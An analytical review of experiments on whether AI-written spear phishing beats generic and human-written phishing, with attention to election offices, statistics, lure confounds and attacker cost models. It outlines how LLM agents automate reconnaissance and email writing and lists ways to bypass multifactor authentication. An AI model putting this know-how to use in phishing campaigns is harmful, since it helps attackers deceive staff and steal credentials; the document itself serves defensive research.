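# Does AI make spear phishing of election officials more effective? The experimental evidence

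## How phishing works and how experiments measure it

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to click a link, open a file or give up a password. In most phishing, the same message, such as a fake parcel notice, goes to thousands of people. Spear phishing is tailored to a particular person using facts about them, such as their job, their colleagues or a conference they are about to attend. Someone used to have to spend time tailoring the message to each target. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that generate text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now look up the facts and write the message without human help.

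Election offices keep voter registration records, and their staff have to open email from strangers, so it matters whether AI makes spear phishing against them more effective. One view is that AI raises the threat because it gives any attacker messages as good as an expert's for a few cents each. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre leaned this way in a January 2024 assessment, as did *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), which reported an experiment on volunteers. The other view is that human-written phishing already worked well enough for an attacker to get a password without AI. Both sides argue from click rates, which are easy to misread.

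### The steps of an attack

Suppose an attacker wants to get into a county election office's systems. The attacker first chooses a target, say the deputy clerk, whose name and address appear on the county website. The attacker then does reconnaissance, which means collecting public information about the target, and learns from a county newsletter that the clerk will speak at a state conference in May. The conference can serve as the lure, the story or offer used in a phishing message. The attacker sends an email that appears to come from the organisers and asks the clerk to confirm her session through a link. If the spam filter lets the email through and the clerk believes it, she clicks. The link opens a copy of her office's login page, where she types her password, and the attacker tries that password on the real system. If it works, the attacker has access to one account, but still has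 to get from there to anything worth stealing or damaging.

An LLM can do much of the early work. The tool that Heiding and colleagues built did the reconnaissance, wrote the email, sent it and logged the clicks. AI coding agents may also be able to build the fake login page, a step that most earlier research ignored. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) examines this step. Researchers have studied the later steps less. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 56 studies of LLM-written phishing, excludes registering domains, delivering messages and harvesting passwords.

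Experiments usually measure the click rate, which is the share of recipients who click the link. The rate depends on whether "recipients" means everyone who was sent an email or only those whose email arrived. If a researcher sends 1,000 emails, 800 arrive and 40 people click, the rate is 4% of emails sent and 5% of emails delivered.

A click does not always let the attacker in. Some links install malicious software at once by exploiting a flaw in the browser, but an attacker who wants a password needs the victim to type it in. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails that a large research university sent to its faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.47% of them. Among the emails for which the university also recorded password submissions, 2.99% led to one. The two percentages cover different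 sets of emails, so dividing one by the other would not give the share of clickers who submit a password. Still, the gap suggests that many people who click do not go on to enter one.

A stolen password alone won't open an account protected by multifactor authentication, which also requires something like a six-digit code or a tap on a phone prompt. *Phishing Guidance*, a joint guide from three US federal agencies (CISA, NSA and FBI) and MS-ISAC, which serves state and local governments, lists several ways around this protection. The fake page can ask for the code as well, and the attacker then enters it on the real site. An attacker can also persuade a phone company to transfer the victim's number, or send prompts until the victim approves one out of frustration. A physical security key protects against the fake page because it works only at the genuine web address. The same click rate can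 therefore lead to several break-ins at one office and none at another, whether a person or an AI wrote the emails.

### Three comparisons

The claim that AI phishing is "more effective" only has meaning relative to a comparison. AI phishing might be more effective than generic phishing, than a skilled human writer email for email, or than a human writer with the same budget. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another, but the comparisons can give very different results. Suppose an attacker has $100 and wants to target a company with 2,000 employees.

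| Message | Cost of writing | Clicks per 100 emails | Emails that $100 buys | Clicks for $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | $10 for one text | 3 | 2,000 (everyone) | 60 |
| Tailored by AI | $0.05 each | 8 | 2,000 (everyone) | 160 |
| Tailored by a skilled person | $20 each | 20 | 5 | 1 |

AI phishing gets 8 clicks, compared with 3 for generic phishing and 20 for phishing by a skilled person. At equal cost, AI gets far more clicks than the skilled person, because the skilled person's budget runs out after five emails. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a trial on about 7,700 university staff, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*.

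AI's cost advantage depends on a large supply of targets, though. If the company were instead an office of 40 people and the budget rose to $800, AI could write to everyone for $2 and get about three clicks, while the skilled person could write to everyone for the full $800 and get eight. The attacker using AI could spend the remaining $798 on further attempts, but each one would give the office another chance to notice and report the campaign.

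The relevant comparison depends on who is attacking. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI improves an attacker's results or costs compared with what that attacker could do without it. In the example above, a petty fraudster who would otherwise have sent generic phishing messages gains a great deal. An intelligence service with trained writers gains no persuasiveness and may lose some, but it can reach far more people.

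### What each kind of evidence can show

Asking people what they think of a phishing email is the easiest way to test it, but it gives the weakest evidence. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh collected public Instagram posts from 200 people and had five LLMs write 17,916 emails tailored to them. Panels of three LLMs judged these emails, along with 3,937 spear-phishing emails from an industry database of reported phishing, on qualities such as personalisation and credibility. The panels judged 75% to 92% of the AI emails to be personalised, depending on the model that wrote them, compared with 8.6% of the reported emails. The researchers then paid 70 people to read screenshots of a small selection and score how suspicious each email looked, from 1 to 5. The AI emails averaged 2.75 and the reported phishing emails 4.44. People who saw the AI emails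 rated them slightly less suspicious than the genuine office emails mixed in with them, which averaged 3.11.

Those are large gaps, but the raters were strangers to the emails' targets. The Instagram profiles yielded about eight or nine names, places and organisations each, while the emails contained between 17 and 50, most of which the LLMs had made up. A target would immediately spot an invented colleague, which a stranger has no way to do. The comparison emails are also a problem, because they all came from reports, and phishing that people recognise and report is probably clumsier than phishing that works. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues acknowledge the main limit, which is that they measured how plausible the emails seemed and, for ethical reasons, did not test them on their targets. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) has a similar limit, because it is a survey in which people chose whether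 they would open the link, knowing that the phishing was simulated.

Experiments on volunteers have the advantage of recording real clicks. But people who sign up for a study, as those in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues did for a $5 gift card, have some reason to expect unfamiliar email and to be less suspicious of it. Their click rates may therefore be a poor guide to how people in a busy office would respond. Such figures also tend to be repeated without their original source. Chen and colleagues cite an industry report for the claim that AI-enabled phishing "operations" reach click rates of up to 54%, against roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. Heiding and colleagues found the same two percentages in groups of about 25 volunteers. If the industry figure came from their experiment, a result from a small study is being cited as evidence about real attacks.

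The best evidence on the narrow question of whether AI-written emails draw more clicks than human-written ones comes from tests of staff at work. Employees receive the test emails among real ones, and random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between groups to the emails they sent. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared LLM-written and human-written emails on about 9,000 employees of a public university, and the researchers questioned some of the people who went on to enter data. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial at UC San Diego Health, a US hospital system, which sent more than 19,500 employees a simulated phishing email in each of eight months of 2023.

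Workplace trials let test emails through the filters that a real attacker would have to get past. The hospital's security team set its filters to admit the test emails, and when a mistake in those settings affected two groups of employees, the filters quarantined nearly all of the emails sent to them. The click rate from such a trial therefore measures how often people click once a message has reached them. Filters also open links automatically to inspect them, which inflates the click count unless researchers remove those clicks, as Ho and colleagues did with clicks from Microsoft's scanner.

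Incident reports cover actual break-ins, which experiments cannot. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with software vulnerabilities, which overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in. The email security company Mimecast, summarising the same report, writes that the volume of AI-assisted text in malicious emails has doubled, with no measurable increase so far in the success of phishing against organisations. This gives sceptics some support, but incident reports have no control group. If filters and training improved over the same period, AI could have made phishing more persuasive while the success rate stayed flat.

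### Lures and small samples

A trial on real staff can still mislead if the AI's email and the human's email differ in more than who wrote them, because the choice of lure can greatly change the click rate. The hospital trial tested anti-phishing training, which lowered the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of lure made a far bigger difference. An email about an Outlook password fooled 1.82% of recipients, one about a traffic ticket 18.60%, and one about a change to vacation policy 30.80%. Even lures on related subjects had very different click rates. An email about enrolling for staff benefits, which the researchers grouped with the vacation email, fooled 7.62%.

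Suppose a human had written the vacation email and an LLM the password email. The human would have won by 29 points, but the difference in lures could account for almost all of that gap. Statisticians call the lure a confound here, meaning a second difference between the groups that could produce the result on its own. Researchers can remove it by giving both writers the same lure, or reduce its effect by having each write many emails on many subjects. Sending a single human-written email to more people does not help, because the study still samples only one human lure. Picking a good lure is part of a phisher's skill, but one pick is weak evidence of how well the same writer would pick next time. The lures differed between the groups in the experiments of both Heiding and colleagues and Czybik and colleagues.

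Chance is the other thing to allow for. Researchers express it with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of a study. For a click rate *p* among *n* people, the usual approximation is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If 13 out of 25 people click, the click rate is 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 72%. With 2,500 people and the same click rate, the interval narrows to 50% to 54%. The vacation email went to 17,923 hospital employees, so its measured click rate is within about 0.7 percentage points of the true rate for that workforce, and luck cannot explain its lead over the password email.

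Small samples cause the most confusion when two groups get the same result. Suppose 13 of 25 people click on an AI's email and 13 of 25 click on a human's. The difference is zero, but its confidence interval runs from about −28 to +28 percentage points, so the AI's emails could be much more or much less effective than the human's. "No significant difference" means only that the interval includes zero, which it nearly always will with so few people. To show that two writers are equally good, researchers have to choose in advance a gap too small to matter, such as 5 points, and then test enough people for the whole interval to fall within 5 points of zero. Ho and colleagues calculated that a trial needs 2,095 people in each group just to have a 90% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. With 25 in each group, a trial can reliably detect only gaps of around 40 points or more.

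## The case that AI makes spear phishing more effective

### The UK assessments

On 24 January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast for the following two years. The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly make reconnaissance and social engineering (manipulating people, as phishing does) more effective, more efficient and harder to detect. It uses "almost certainly" for a probability of about 95% or more. One reason for the judgement was that AI can write lures without the spelling, grammar and translation mistakes that often give phishing away.

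The analysts expected some attackers to gain more than others. They graded the gains on a scale from "minimal uplift" through "moderate uplift" and "uplift" to "significant uplift".

| Task | Most capable states | Other capable states and organised crime | Novices and opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing and other social engineering | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift (from low base) |
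| Moving from the first account to other systems | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |

Novices gain the most at phishing, but they improve "from low base", so a beginner who improves a great deal may still be worse at it than an intelligence service. The bottom row shows that the analysts expected AI to help attackers get into a network but to be of little use for spreading through it afterwards.

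Their boldest forecast was that by 2025 LLMs would make it "difficult for everyone, regardless of their level of cyber security understanding" to tell whether an email or password reset request was genuine. They gave no probability for this forecast, though they did for most of their other judgements.

All of this is the NCSC's intelligence judgement, which drew on classified material as well as open sources. The agency published no click rates, so readers have to take its word that phishing would become more effective and cannot work out by how much.

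The NCSC updated its view on 7 May 2025 in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It still listed social engineering among the tasks for which attackers were almost certainly using AI, and still expected novices to gain "from a low base". But it dropped the table and did not repeat the forecast that everyone would struggle to recognise phishing. It now thought it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI that helps attackers find and exploit software flaws. That fits Verizon's later finding that software flaws had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way for attackers to get in.

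### The 2023 study

The NCSC gave no numbers, but experiments have produced some. For *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues recruited 112 people at a university and sent each one an email aimed at Starbucks customers. One group got an existing phishing email. A second got an email that GPT-4 wrote from a one-sentence request for a gift card offer. A third got an email that the researchers wrote themselves using the V-Triad, a set of rules that one of them, Arun Vishwanath, had developed for making phishing credible and relevant. The fourth got an email that GPT-4 wrote using the V-Triad.

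The researchers reported click rates of 19–28% for the existing phishing email, 30–44% for GPT-4, 69–79% for the human-designed email and 43–81% for the combination. GPT-4 alone therefore did somewhat better than ordinary phishing and much worse than skilled people. IBM's security testers found a narrower gap between human and AI emails in the same year. According to SecurityWeek, 14% of people clicked on their human-written email and 11% on their AI-written one.

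### The 2024 experiment

In 2024, Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath studied the question again with new colleagues, using a tool that automated the whole process. The final version of that work is Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. The researchers recruited 101 volunteers through flyers and university mailing lists, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and asked for their affiliation and field of work. They then randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups.

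| Group | What each person received | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The same adapted spam email | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Human expert | The same email, written by the researchers | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| AI | An email written for that person | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| AI with human-in-the-loop | The same as the AI group, after a human check | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The control email advertised a research workshop that charged a fee. The human expert email, supposedly from a researcher at a well-known university, offered research assistant posts on interdisciplinary projects and gave a deadline for applying. For the two AI groups, an agent running on GPT-4o searched the web for each volunteer and compiled a profile, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write the email. In an example the team generated about one of its own members, the email praised his recent paper on LLMs and phishing detection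 and invited him to collaborate.

The researchers graded the profiles themselves and judged 88% to be accurate and sufficient. Another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described someone else. The volunteers had given their affiliation and field, which helped the tool find the right person even when the name was common.

In the human-in-the-loop group, two of the researchers checked each profile and email. They changed the text of 48% of the emails, usually by a word or two, and corrected 8% of the profiles. Each AI group produced 14 clicks, so the checking made no visible difference.

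The clearest result is that AI spear phishing beat generic phishing by 42 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 20 to 65, so the gap is large even at the low end. The practical advantage may be larger, because the control email began as real spam that some email programs rejected, and the researchers toned it down until it got through. Spam filters blocked none of the AI emails, even though no IT department had exempted the study's emails from filtering.

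Personalisation seems to be part of the reason. When the researchers asked the volunteers what had made their email trustworthy, about 40% of the answers from the AI groups mentioned personal relevance, compared with about 20% from the human expert group and none from the control group. *Engineered Persuasion*, the survey of what people say they would do, also found that personalisation helps. In it, 180 US workers rated emails written by GPT-4o with four levels of personal detail, from the name of their workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. Each extra level raised the odds of choosing to open the link by 28%, so the odds at the highest level were roughly double those at the lowest. However, incorrect details made people suspicious, so an attacker with less accurate profiles than these would gain less.

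The comparison with generic phishing is easy to misreport. Microsoft gives the same two percentages, for AI-automated phishing and "standard attempts", and calls the difference a 4.5-fold increase. PC Gamer reported this under the headline *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often than human ones*. It also quotes a line from Microsoft about profits rising "up to 50 times", which suggests that the figures come from this experiment. If they do, the headline is wrong, because the email that skilled humans wrote did as well as the AI's.

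### Did AI match the human experts?

Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI now performs "on par with human experts". The click rates are nearly identical, but with 24 people in one group and 26 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about plus or minus 28 percentage points, too wide to establish parity. The researchers had calculated that they needed 100 to 125 participants by assuming a large effect, which was reasonable for comparing AI with spam but not for comparing it with human experts.

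A formatting mistake makes the human result even less reliable. In 11 of the 24 human expert emails, the link extended past the intended words to the end of the message. Eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the email as designed. As the researchers point out, this difference could be chance. But if the mistake did attract clicks, perhaps because the link was hard to miss, then the 38% from the correct emails is the better estimate of what the experts achieved, and the AI did better, although 13 people are too few to tell.

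The bigger problem is that the two groups got different lures. Everyone in the human expert group got the same email, designed to appeal to students and researchers in any field, while each person in the AI group got an email about their own work. The AI therefore had much more information to use, but its emails only matched the experts' results. One explanation is that a well-chosen lure works about as well as detailed personal facts, at least among university people who might want a research job. Another is that the AI wrote less persuasively than the experts and made up for it with better information. The experiment cannot separate the two, because no group received emails that a human expert had researched and written for each person. Skilled humans normally spear phish that way, so the experiment did not compare the AI with the strongest human method.

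The two studies are weak evidence of a trend, although AI trailed human phishers in 2023 and matched them in 2024. The AI's click rate rose from 30–44% to 54%, but the human click rate fell from 69–79% to 54%, and that fall accounts for about as much of the narrowing as the AI's improvement does. Human phishers presumably did not get worse in a year. More likely, the Starbucks gift card offered in 2023 was a better lure than the research post offered in 2024. The researchers' grading of the AI's emails is somewhat more direct evidence of progress. They judged that 71% needed no changes in 2024, up from 25% in 2023, though they were grading the output of their own tool.

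Volunteers who are expecting email may click more readily than staff at work. But according to the 2024 preprint, only 60 of the 101 either clicked or claimed their reward within a week, so some of the rest may never have opened the email, which would lower the click rates. All four groups shared these conditions, so they affect the size of the click rates more than the order of the groups. The link led to a survey about the study, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone would go on to type in a password.

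### What an email costs

An AI that only matches the experts still raises the threat if it costs much less. To measure the saving, two of the researchers did the tool's job by hand for four targets. They spent 23 minutes per target collecting information and another 10 writing the email, about 34 minutes in total. The AI did both for about four cents. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, reports a similar cost of about three cents per email from the later trial on university staff.

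Heiding and colleagues built a model to turn these savings into profit. For each person targeted, it comes to

profit = *m* × *p* × *q* − *C* − *w* × *t*,

where *m* is the money from a successful attack ($136, an industry estimate), *p* is the click rate, *q* is the share of clicks that lead to any money, *C* is the cost of sending the email and running the AI, *w* is the hourly wage the attacker could earn elsewhere, and *t* is the time spent. Nobody has good data on *q* for phishing. The researchers borrowed rates from online marketing, where 0.6% of clicks lead to a sale in the worst-performing industry, 2.35% in the median one and 7.9% in the best. With the median rate, the model gives these results:

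| | Control | Human expert | AI | AI with human-in-the-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per email | 15 min | 30 min | 1 min | 4 min 24 s |
| Profit per hour at the average US wage ($34.55) | −$33.10 | −$31.10 | $65.70 | $7.40 |
| Profit per hour at the global average wage ($2.25) | −$0.80 | $1.20 | $98.00 | $39.70 |

A negative number means that the attacker would earn more in an ordinary job. Full automation is the most profitable option at every wage and value of *q* that the researchers tried, and paying a human to check the emails lowers the profit.

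The researchers summarise this as AI raising profitability by up to 50 times, but the multiple is a poor guide. At the global average wage, AI makes about 80 times as much per hour as the human expert if 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, and 36 times as much if 7.9% do. The ratio is higher in the first case only because the human's profit there is close to zero.

An attacker also has to build the tool. The researchers put this at 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120, and calculated how many people an attacker would have to target to earn it back. In the median case, each target brings in $1.72, less five cents in costs and about four cents of the attacker's time, which leaves $1.63. Dividing $16,120 by that gives just under 9,900 targets. The published figures are 2,832 targets if 7.9% of clicks pay, 9,878 if 2.35% do and 45,860 if 0.6% do. (The 2024 preprint, which people still quote,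 has 2,859, 10,213 and 54,123, because it used a higher foreign wage.)

These numbers depend heavily on the 54% click rate. If only 10% of people clicked, the median case would need about 69,000 targets. But attackers may not have to build their own tools. The NCSC thought it almost certain that capable groups would sell AI tools to anyone willing to pay, which would spread the development cost across many buyers.

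A more serious weakness is that the model overstates the time behind the human expert's 54% click rate. It allows 30 minutes for every email the expert sends, but the 54% came from a single text sent to all 24 people in the group. That works out to 75 seconds per person, close to the one minute allowed for the AI. With that change and the median *q*, the AI's very large lead shrinks to $66 an hour against about $48 for the human expert, at US wages.

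The same problem affects the control group, since generic phishing sends everyone the same text. If the attacker writes it once, generic phishing earns about 36 cents per target at the median *q* and needs no special tool. The attacker would then have to target more than 12,000 people before AI became more profitable.

Heiding and colleagues would reply that their one human-written email worked because its recipients were so alike, and that an expert would need to write a new one for each kind of target. That is a fair point, and it means AI's real cost advantage is in targeting large, varied groups.

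The model also covers only attackers who want money. The researchers say it leaves out espionage and attacks meant to disrupt or to damage a reputation, such as the 2016 spear phishing of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. An attacker intent on getting into one particular inbox will be willing to spend 34 minutes on it, and the researchers name this kind of attack as an exception to their finding that full automation is always the better choice.

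### AI as a filter

AI could offset some of the advantage it gives attackers if it also catches phishing. Heiding and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails, most of them written by AI, and 18 legitimate ones. They asked how likely each was to be suspicious and counted any score of 50% or more as a detection. Claude caught 353 of the phishing emails (97.25%) and flagged none of the legitimate ones. It caught every phishing email written by an AI or a human expert, and the ten it missed were ordinary phishing emails from public collections and one researcher's inbox.

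Detection depended heavily on the model. Given the same task, GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI emails sent to the volunteers and flagged two of the 18 legitimate ones.

The detection rate is impressive, but 18 legitimate emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A filter that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine mail would have about a 40% chance of making no mistakes on 18 emails, yet it would be impractical for daily use. The researchers cite an estimate that about 1% of email is phishing. At that rate, out of 10,000 emails, the filter would catch about 97 of the 100 phishing emails and hold back 495 genuine ones. The AI-written emails in the test also all came from the same set of instructions, and nobody had revised them to get past the detector, as a real attacker could.

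### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both date from 2024, and AI companies have released much stronger models since. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, carried a Reuters report on a later trial that Heiding helped run, in which 108 older Americans received phishing emails written by five chatbots. About 11% of the volunteers clicked. Five of the nine emails drew clicks: two by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude. The trial shows that chatbots available in 2025 could write phishing emails that worked on some people, but it doesn't show whether they did so better than a person would, because it had no human-written emails for comparison.

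The largest comparison comes from a company with something to sell. Hoxhunt, which trains employees by sending them simulated phishing, has pitted AI against its own professional phishing writers since 2023. In *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025), it reports these click rates among its customers' employees:

| | 2023 | November 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.9% | 2.1% | 2.78% |
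| Human professionals | 4.2% | 2.3% | 2.25% |

Hoxhunt sent 70,000 AI-generated emails in each of the last two rounds, so chance is a much smaller concern than in the volunteer experiment. AI trailed humans by 31% in 2023 and led them by 24% in 2025, and the company added these figures to announce a 55% improvement in AI relative to humans. The click rate for the AI emails was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023, but Hoxhunt warns against comparing the two rates directly because it had replaced a single ChatGPT prompt with a purpose-built agent in the meantime.

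The AI agent's lead in March 2025 comes to about one extra click for every 190 emails. If the lead is real, it is the best evidence so far that AI can get more clicks per email than professionals can, and from people at work. But Hoxhunt sells the agent, and it does not report how many human-written emails it sent or whether it randomly assigned employees to receive AI or human emails. The agent also invented some attacks and improved others that humans had written. Hoxhunt does not report the two separately, so some of the AI's clicks may have come from lures devised by the people it was compared with.

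## The case that human-written phishing was already adequate

Some security specialists think AI changes little, because phishing already worked well without it. Splunk, a security software company, argues that AI won't "suddenly increase the sophistication of phishing attacks because they are already quite sophisticated". Its security strategist Tamara Chacon said in early 2024 that AI makes a phishing email "quicker to push out" but "doesn't create a superior phisher", according to TechTarget's *NCSC says AI will increase ransomware, cyberthreats*. Her colleague Ryan Kovar said in TechTarget's *Splunk AI isn't making spear phishing more effective* that companies already defending against social engineering are "probably fine against the AI version".

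These remarks combine three claims that each need separate evidence: that people already fell for human-written messages, that AI writes no better than a competent person, and that the obstacles and defences that matter lie outside the text.

### Phishing before AI

Plenty of evidence shows that phishing worked without AI. The public university in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* logged 1,947 phishing incidents in 2022, which was nearly over when ChatGPT came out, and 2,245 in 2023. The paper also cites an earlier analysis of 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organisations. In that analysis, attackers who had taken over an employee's account mostly sent generic messages, and many of these attacks still captured further accounts.

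An attacker may need only one victim. If each of *n* recipients has the same chance *p* of clicking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one clicks is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A click rate of 5% is realistic for a generic human-written email. The German university where Czybik and colleagues ran their trial had recorded 5.3% and 7.0% in two training campaigns in 2024. At 5%, an attacker who writes to 100 people has a 99.4% chance of at least one click, so doubling the rate to 10% adds almost nothing. But in a team of ten, doubling it raises the chance from 40% to 65%. Human-written phishing is therefore adequate for an attacker with many targets who needs one click, and less so for one with few targets or one who needs several clicks to get a usable password.

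Czybik and colleagues cite a 2023 report in which the email security company Barracuda Networks linked spear phishing to 66% of data breaches, although it made up only 0.1% of phishing emails. Sceptics can use this to argue that human-written spear phishing was already good enough. But if spear phishing was rare because it took so much time, AI removes the main limit on it.

### AI text against human text

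Splunk's own test is weak evidence that AI writes no better than people. In *Old School vs. New School*, Chacon's team drafted three spear phishing emails in English and had four security professionals translate them into Chinese, Korean, Farsi and Russian. Three generative AI tools and two older translation services then translated them back into English. The team showed ten of these translations to 100 people and asked which ones AI had produced. The participants were right 48% of the time, no better than chance, and Chacon concluded that "our adversaries' jobs are safe from AI right now".

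The test compared AI with older translation software, so it is weak evidence of how AI compares with human writers. It also didn't measure clicks, and people who can't tell which tool translated an email may still find one email far more convincing than another. TechTarget nonetheless reported that the emails were equally effective whether AI, older software or a human had written them.

IBM's 2023 comparison did measure behaviour, and the human's email beat the AI's by 14% to 11%. IBM sent the AI's email to more than 800 employees of a healthcare company. If about as many got the human's, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from just below zero to about 6 percentage points, so the human's lead could be due to chance. Two other organisations withdrew after reading both emails because they expected too many staff to click. Stephanie Carruthers, who led the test, told SecurityWeek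 that the AI's emails kept improving as she refined her instructions.

*Lateral Phishing* is a much better test of writing ability. The researchers gave GPT-4 and a communications professional the same three instructions: write an email in which a supervisor asks for details about professional development, a university-wide email about reserving glasses for a solar eclipse, and a remote job offer from an unfamiliar colleague. Neither researched the recipients. The emails appeared to come from inside the university and bypassed its filters, and each of 9,129 employees received one.

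| Lure | Clicked on human's email | Clicked on GPT-4's email |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| Eclipse glasses | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| All emails | 10.9% | 12.2% |

GPT-4's overall click rate was 1.2 percentage points higher than the human's, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 2.5. That interval is narrow enough to be real evidence that the two were close, unlike the tie among 50 volunteers in the 2024 experiment. The whole lead comes from the eclipse email, without which the click rates are 13.1% for the human and 13.0% for GPT-4. One email from each writer is not enough to show that GPT-4 is generally better at topical lures. About 44% of the people who clicked then entered data, with almost no difference between the writers.

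The researchers may have narrowed the gap when they lightly edited the human's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency. This removed the confound of different lures, but also some of the choices that a skilled phisher would make.

*The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of workplaces. According to Heiding and colleagues, the study tested traditional, QR-code and LLM-written phishing on employees of three organisations. Czybik and colleagues report that it had 36,699 participants and click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and that the LLM-written emails beat traditional phishing in some cases. AI phishing can therefore work very well on real staff, but in this study it did not consistently outperform the traditional kind.

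### The trial on 7,700 university staff

Unlike these workplace tests, a study by Czybik and colleagues at TU Braunschweig compared an AI with a person who had researched each target. It was part of the university's phishing awareness training. Of the university's 7,741 staff, 4,010 had public information linked to their email addresses. For 3,310 of them, an automated system searched the web for each address and read the first five results. LLMs then wrote a profile of each person, picked one of 12 invented senders, such as a conference organiser, and composed an email.

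A senior researcher with phishing expertise did the same job by hand for 100 randomly chosen people, using the same information and senders. The researcher had five minutes per person to read and two to write. The remaining 4,331 staff got one of two generic emails. One was a password reset for a file-sharing service, which the team adapted from earlier training, and the other was a staff survey invitation, which GPT-4o wrote.

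A week before the first emails went out, the university told everyone about the training and asked them to delete anything suspicious. It also let the test emails past its spam filter.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by an LLM | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Spear phishing, by LLMs | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Spear phishing, by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

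Czybik and colleagues report a 10.0% click rate for LLM spear phishing because they divided clicks by the 3,310 emails sent. The other rates are based on emails delivered.

The results give sceptics a good deal of support. The two generic emails did about equally well, though they used different lures. The person's spear phishing got 2.3 times as many clicks per email as the AI's. Only 99 emails were delivered, so the 95% confidence interval for the person's click rate is wide (about 17% to 34%), but even the low end is well above the AI's rate.

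The reply is that nobody can write thousands of such emails by hand. Czybik and colleagues put the AI's cost at about $0.03 per email, which comes to $0.29 per click. At seven minutes per email and the average US wage that Heiding and colleagues used, a person's time costs about $4 per email, or nearly $17 per click. At their global average wage of $2.25 an hour, it still costs about $1.08 per click. To match the AI's 330 clicks, the researcher would have had to spend roughly 160 hours writing about 1,360 emails. These figures leave out the cost of building the AI system.

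### How much personalisation added

Czybik and colleagues say that LLM spear phishing "almost triples" the click rate of generic phishing. That overstates the effect of personalisation, because everyone who got an AI-tailored email had public information online, while 86% of those sent a generic email had none. People without public information clicked on only 3.6% of the generic emails delivered to them, perhaps partly because some of their accounts were inactive.

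The paper's more precise figure, an increase of 2.74 times, also has a problem, because it matches the ratio between all spear phishing and all generic phishing and so includes the human's much more successful emails.

The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison. They had sorted everyone with such information into three groups by the length of their AI-written profile.

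| Length of profile | Clicked on AI spear phishing | Clicked on generic email | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |
| All | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |

Among comparable people, AI spear phishing got about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic phishing. The 95% confidence interval, about 1.25 to 2.5, excludes both no advantage and a tripling of clicks. Some of the advantage may come from the lures, since an invitation to a conference might attract more clicks than a password reset even without any personal details.

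For people with long profiles, the AI's emails did barely better than generic ones. Czybik and colleagues found that the models used the extra information poorly. Given a long profile, they paraphrased more and drifted from its subject, so the email contained fewer concrete details about the target. Another possible explanation is that people with long profiles are more careful. They clicked on generic emails about as often as the others did, which counts against this, but ten clicks are too few to settle it. People with long profiles may also get more genuine invitations and so be used to ignoring them.

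### Why the two main experiments disagree

Heiding and colleagues found that AI and human experts did equally well, at 54%, while Czybik and colleagues found that a person did far better than AI. Chance explains at most part of this disagreement. The person's lead in Czybik's German trial was 14 percentage points, which would fit within the uncertainty of plus or minus 28 points in Heiding's volunteer experiment. In proportion, however, the person did 2.3 times as well as the AI, and the volunteer results are hard to reconcile with a human advantage of more than about 1.7 times.

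In the volunteer experiment, only the AI wrote a separate email for each recipient. In the German trial, the human writer did so too and had the same facts as the AI, which would be expected to make the human-written emails more effective.

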